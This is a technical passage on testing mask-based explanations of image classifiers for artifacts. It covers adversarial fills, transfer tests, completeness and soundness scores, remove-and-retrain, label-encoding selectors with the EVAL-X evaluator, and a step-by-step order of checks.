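*AIM* (Hsieh, Fang and Wei, 2026) fills masked features with adversarial values. The method, Adversarial Information Masking, first computes an adversarial copy of the whole input that is strong enough to reduce the network's accuracy to about chance. It then copies values from this version into the features that a map ranks highest, and separately into those it ranks lowest. A good map should produce a large gap between the two accuracy curves.

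Hsieh and colleagues also tested the fill using a random ranking, which contains no information and so should give a gap of zero. They compared three fills on images, audio and EEG (recordings of the brain's electrical activity).

| Data | Adversarial values | Interpolation from neighbours | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 0.000 | 0.022 | −0.001 |
| Audio waveforms | 0.003 | 0.006 | 0.003 |
| Audio spectrograms | 0.001 | 0.088 | 0.002 |
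| EEG channels | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.046 |
| EEG time windows | 0.003 | 0.006 | 0.126 |
| EEG frequency bands | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.069 |

Filling masked features with zeros does badly on this test for EEG but passes for images and audio, although zeroed pixels are known to distort an image classifier's output. Zeros can pass despite this distortion because the top fifth and the bottom fifth of a random ranking are both random samples of the features. A fill that distorts every masked image equally lowers both curves by the same amount and leaves no gap. Passing therefore shows that the procedure treats the two orders alike, but it is only weak evidence about whether the fill causes artifacts.

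In the same experiment, Hsieh and colleagues hid between 5% and 50% of the image features in random order. Replacing the hidden features with zeros caused, on average, 76% of the accuracy loss that hiding everything causes, compared with 53% for adversarial values. Zeros also gave contradictory rankings of the explanation methods. In six of nine image settings, methods that did well when the high-ranked features were hidden first tended to do badly when the low-ranked features were hidden first.

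Neither study included optimised masks, which need particular caution. An artifact in such a mask marks pixels where a small change has a large effect on the network. Adversarial values at those pixels will also have a large effect, so the mask may score well because of the artifact.

### Transfer to other fills

A transfer test keeps the region the mask selects but discards the mask's exact values and its fill. Fong and Vedaldi's masks passed such a test on 5,000 images with all three fills. The researchers made the mask values all-or-nothing using cut-offs from 0 to 0.95, and cut-offs between 0.2 and 0.6 tended to produce masks that covered the part the original had marked.

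The simplification matters in the 10,000-pixel example, where the deletion game succeeded by fading half of the pixels by 9%. A cut-off of 0.5 turns every mask value into 1, so nothing is removed and the probability returns to 0.50. If the mask instead deletes 250 evenly scattered pixels completely, the cut-off alone doesn't change it, because its values are already 0 or 1. Blurring the mask first evens out its values to 0.975, which the cut-off then turns into 1, so no pixels are deleted.

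Fong and Vedaldi also checked individual masks by hand. For a photograph that the network had labelled "chocolate sauce", the mask marked a spoon more strongly than the jar of sauce. They covered each object separately with a plain box, and hiding the spoon lowered the score more. A plain box has no fine structure that could cause an artifact, so this is good evidence that the network responds to the spoon. They suggest that the training photographs for this class contain more spoons than jars, which seemed to be true of the ones they looked at.

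Gupta and colleagues optimised masks by filling the removed area with pixels from a random training photograph, drawing new photographs at every step, and then tested the masks with grey. These masks kept more of the original probability under grey than masks that the same method had optimised with grey (0.84 against 0.64 on the completeness measure described below). They attribute this to the harder task, in which the mask has to preserve the class despite the presence of another image.

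A mask can pass a transfer test even if the network did not use the region, because the region may be large or all the fills may produce the same unnatural hole. Placing the same shape elsewhere in the picture is a useful control. A correct mask can also fail the test if a fill resembles the evidence it replaces. For example, if a network recognises pandas by their black eye patches, painting the patches black will hardly change its output.

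Fong and Vedaldi trained a classifier to tell adversarially attacked photographs from clean ones by their masks. Trained on 4,000 images and tested on 1,000, it reached 93.6% accuracy, much better than with other methods' heatmaps. But it can't rule out an artifact that the mask search itself produces on a clean photograph, because it did not learn what such masks look like.

### Running the same search for a wrong label

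If a search can find a convincing mask for "cat" in a photograph of a ship, its mask for "ship" is weak evidence. Gupta and colleagues use this idea to define two measures, completeness and soundness, named after properties of proof systems in logic. A masking method is complete if it can justify every label that the network considers likely, and sound if it can't justify any others.

Write $f(a)$ for the probability of label $a$ on the full image and $g(a)$ for the insertion score of the mask that the method finds for $a$, with grey as the fill. The completeness $\alpha$ and the soundness $\beta$ are

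$$\alpha=\min\left\{\frac{\max(g(a),\epsilon_1)}{f(a)},\,1\right\},\qquad \beta=\min\left\{\frac{\max(f(a),\epsilon_2)}{g(a)},\,1\right\}.$$

The thresholds $\epsilon_1=0.01$ and $\epsilon_2=0.001$ prevent tiny probabilities from dominating the result. Gupta and colleagues take the worst value over all labels for each image, then average these values over images.

For one photograph, the network gave "desk" a probability of 0.67 and "desktop computer" 0.13. With a weak smoothness penalty, the search found a mask for "desktop computer" with an insertion score of 0.29, more than twice the original probability, and a soundness of 0.44. A penalty ten times as strong lowered the insertion score to 0.15 and raised the soundness to 0.89.

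A smoothness penalty does not always help this much. For a photograph of a bird, the network gave "frog" a probability of at most 0.00001, but a search with the penalty still found a mask for "frog" with an insertion score of 0.71. The soundness for that label is $0.001/0.71$, or about 0.0014.

The next table shows what smoothness and upsampling contribute. The standard search learns one mask value for each 4-by-4 pixel block and uses the stronger penalty.

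| Method | Completeness | Soundness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard search | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| One mask value per pixel | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Smoothness penalty ten times weaker | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| Random map | 0.38 | 0.69 |

Removing either restriction makes it slightly easier to justify the right labels and much easier to justify the wrong ones. This is a better reason to use smooth masks than that they look natural, because soundness does not depend on what a person sees. Gupta and colleagues point out that what looks like an artifact to a person may be relevant to the network, as the scattered pixels in Carter and colleagues' work may have been.

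They also prove that smoothness can help in a linear classifier unrelated to images. They shuffle the inputs and allow only masks that keep one unbroken interval. If the intervals are long enough, then with high probability at least one supports the predicted label and none supports the opposite label. The required length grows with the logarithm of the number of inputs and shrinks as the classifier's margin grows.

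This is because a long interval is a fair sample of all the inputs. Suppose 6,000 of 10,000 pixels have a weight of +0.01 and 4,000 have −0.01, in random order, and every pixel has the value 1. The full score is +20. A free mask can reach −40 by keeping only the pixels with negative weights. An interval of 500 pixels contains about 300 positive weights and 200 negative ones, and the chance that even one such interval has a negative score is below 3%. Intervals of 5 pixels are too short, since nearly a third of them have a negative score.

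A soundness score can be misleading if a method returns the same mask for every label, because it then never produces a mask meant to support a wrong label. A masking network by Phang and colleagues reached a soundness of 0.84 this way. When Gupta and colleagues changed their own method to do the same, its soundness rose sharply and its completeness did not change. They therefore recommend also checking completeness for the less likely labels.

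Soundness can also miss an artifact when the label is correct. If the network gives "barn" a probability of 0.99, no mask can raise it much further, so even a barn outline that the mask has drawn gets a perfect soundness score for that label. Soundness can also be low when there is no artifact. In a photograph of a dog and a ball, the network may give almost all of the probability to "dog". A mask that keeps only the ball then gets a low score because it raises the probability of "ball", even though the ball is in the picture.

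The absent-class test of Wagner and colleagues makes the same kind of check with very unlikely classes, where innocent explanations are rarer.

### Retraining on the altered images

ROAR (remove and retrain), which Hooker and colleagues introduced in 2019, tries to separate the effect of losing information from the effect of showing a network unfamiliar inputs. Researchers replace the highest-ranked pixels in every training and test image with a fixed value, then train a new network on the altered images. Because the new network has seen such replacements during training, they are no longer out of distribution. If its accuracy still falls, the removed pixels contained information that the rest of the image lacks. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) reports that Hooker and colleagues found many gradient-based rankings were often no better than random ones.

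However, the map explains the original network, not the new one. In Janzing and colleagues' example, two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are always equal and the model reads only $x_1$, so a correct map ranks $x_1$ first. After $x_1$ is removed, a new network learns to read $x_2$ and is as accurate as the original. This makes $x_1$ appear unimportant and the correct map appear wrong.

The shape of the hole can also reveal the class. If every picture in a dataset shows either a vertical or a horizontal bar, a perfect map marks the bar, and removing the bar leaves a hole with the same direction. The new network then classifies every picture correctly from the direction of the hole, which gives the perfect map the worst possible result.

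Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, measured how much this matters. With $C$ for the class, $M$ for the mask and $x'$ for the altered image, the information that a new network can learn from splits into three terms:

$$I(C;x') = I(C;x'\mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M\mid x').$$

Here the mutual information $I(C;x')$ measures how much the altered image reduces uncertainty about the class. The first term on the right is what the pixels add once the mask is known. The second is what the mask reveals by itself. The last is the part of the mask's information that can't be recovered from the altered image. When the fill is a fixed colour, it is easy to see where pixels were removed, so the last term is close to zero and nearly all of the mask's information passes to the new network.

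To estimate the second term, Rong and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on the masks alone. The masks carried almost as much information about the class as the altered images did. A retraining score with a fixed fill may therefore depend mostly on the outline of the removed region. Rong and colleagues instead fill the region by noisy linear imputation, which interpolates from the surrounding pixels and adds a little noise to make the outline harder to recover. However, interpolation can rebuild some of the removed content, as an inpainter can.

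The same control would show how much of the accuracy that Carter and colleagues measured on selected pixels came from the pixels' positions.

### Selectors that encode the label

When a network learns to choose the features, its choice can become the main way that information about the label reaches the predictor. In the methods that Jethani and colleagues criticise, a selector takes the whole input and decides which features to keep, and a predictor receives only those features and predicts the label. The two networks train together, so they can learn a code in which the choice of features signals the label. With one such method, L2X, a selector kept a single pixel of each handwritten digit, and the predictor was still right 96.0% of the time. The selector recognises a "3" and keeps a pixel whose position stands for "3". The predictor then identifies the digit from that position, since the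 brightness of one pixel can't distinguish ten digits.

Jethani and colleagues prove that such codes are the best solution under the training objective. If the input determines the label and there are at least as many features as classes, a selector with a size penalty ends up keeping at most one feature.

A picture with two pixels is enough to show the problem. Each pixel is 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently of the other, and the label is 1 if the two pixels differ and 0 if they are the same. Either pixel alone leaves the label at 50–50. Now let the selector keep the left pixel when the label is 1 and the right pixel when it is 0. The predictor ignores the pixel's value, looks at which one remains, and is always right. The choice of pixel contains information about the label that the pixel's value does not, which we can write as

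$$P(y\mid x_S,\ \text{selector chose } S)\neq P(y\mid x_S).$$

In this example the correct label has a probability of 1 on the left and 0.5 on the right. Retraining would not expose the code, because a new network trained on the selected pixels would learn it too.

EVAL-X, the test that Jethani and colleagues propose, uses a separate evaluator that never trains with the selector. They train it on inputs from which each feature is removed at random with a probability of one half:

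$$\max_{\eta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\,\mathbb{E}_{r\sim\text{Bern}(0.5)}\big[\log q_\eta(y\mid m(x,r))\big].$$

Here $q_\eta$ is the evaluator, $r$ the random selection and $m(x,r)$ the input with the other features replaced by a placeholder. Because features are removed at random, the positions of the remaining ones carry no information about the label, so the evaluator can't learn a code. For the two-pixel picture, it gives the correct label a probability of 0.5 if the selector keeps only one pixel, whichever one that is, and 1 if it keeps both. If the selector uses a code, accuracy therefore drops from perfect to guessing, which reveals the code.

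The evaluator can miss a subtler kind of encoding. Suppose a third pixel works as a switch, so that the label equals the left pixel when the switch is 1 and the right pixel when it is 0. A selector that keeps only the pixel that decides the label will leave out the switch. Given a left pixel with the value 1, for example, the evaluator assigns label 1 a probability of 0.75. Its most likely label is always correct, so the selection passes with 100% accuracy even though it omits the switch, which matters in every picture. Only the probability of 0.75, compared with 1 when the switch is included, indicates that something is missing. Jethani and colleagues show that jointly trained selectors do leave out such switches, and suggest that in medical data, a blood test that determines which other examinations are informative could act as one.

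Small selections also cause a practical problem. If the evaluator is trained on images that keep each of 784 pixels with a probability of one half, nearly every training image has between 350 and 434 visible pixels. An image with one visible pixel is then out-of-distribution for the evaluator too. Training on a range of selection sizes, as Hase and colleagues do with text, would reduce this problem.

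Masks optimised against a fixed network are less prone to codes of this kind, because the network can't learn a code from the mask. They can still exploit the network's existing responses. An evaluator trained on random masks can show whether the kept pixels support the label. If the aim is to explain the original network, the evaluator can learn from that network's outputs instead of the true labels. But it is still a separate network, so if the two disagree, the mask may contain an artifact, or the original network may rely on evidence that the evaluator did not learn to use.

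### An order for testing one mask

Some of these tests take only a few passes through the network, while others require a mask for every image in a dataset. For a single mask, it makes sense to run the quicker tests first, because if the mask fails them, the others are rarely worth running.

1. **Simplify the mask.** Blur it slightly, round its values to 0 or 1, and check the score again. If the effect disappears, it came from partial values or fine structure.
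2. **Change the fill and move the region.** Use at least one fill that the search did not use, and compare the result with the same shape at other places in the picture. If the other places work equally well, the mask's location means little.
3. **Look for direct traces.** The hallucination score counts new edges in a masked image. For gates, the share of dead units that became active serves a similar purpose.
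4. **Repeat the search for other labels.** Keep all settings the same, and include labels that are clearly absent. If it succeeds for those as well, success for the original label is weak evidence.
5. **Train a classifier on the masks alone.** This step and the next need masks for many images. If the masks reveal the class without any pixels, retraining scores for this method are unreliable.
6. **Use a separate evaluator.** Train it on random selections of about the same size as the masks.

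Deletion and insertion scores are useful mainly for comparing methods, and then only next to a random map and a blob in the centre.

The fourth step can catch artifacts that survive the first two. In one example, the original 10,000-pixel model has its weights in random order, and the mask is made of blocks of 8 by 8 pixels. Removing the most useful 12% of the blocks raises the probability of one class from 0.50 to 0.92, but the same search for the opposite class removes a different 12% and also raises that class's probability to 0.92. Without this second search, the first mask would seem meaningful, because the same shape placed elsewhere does much worse. Its blocks are also large enough to survive a slight blur, its values are already 0 or 1, and another dark fill has nearly the same effect.
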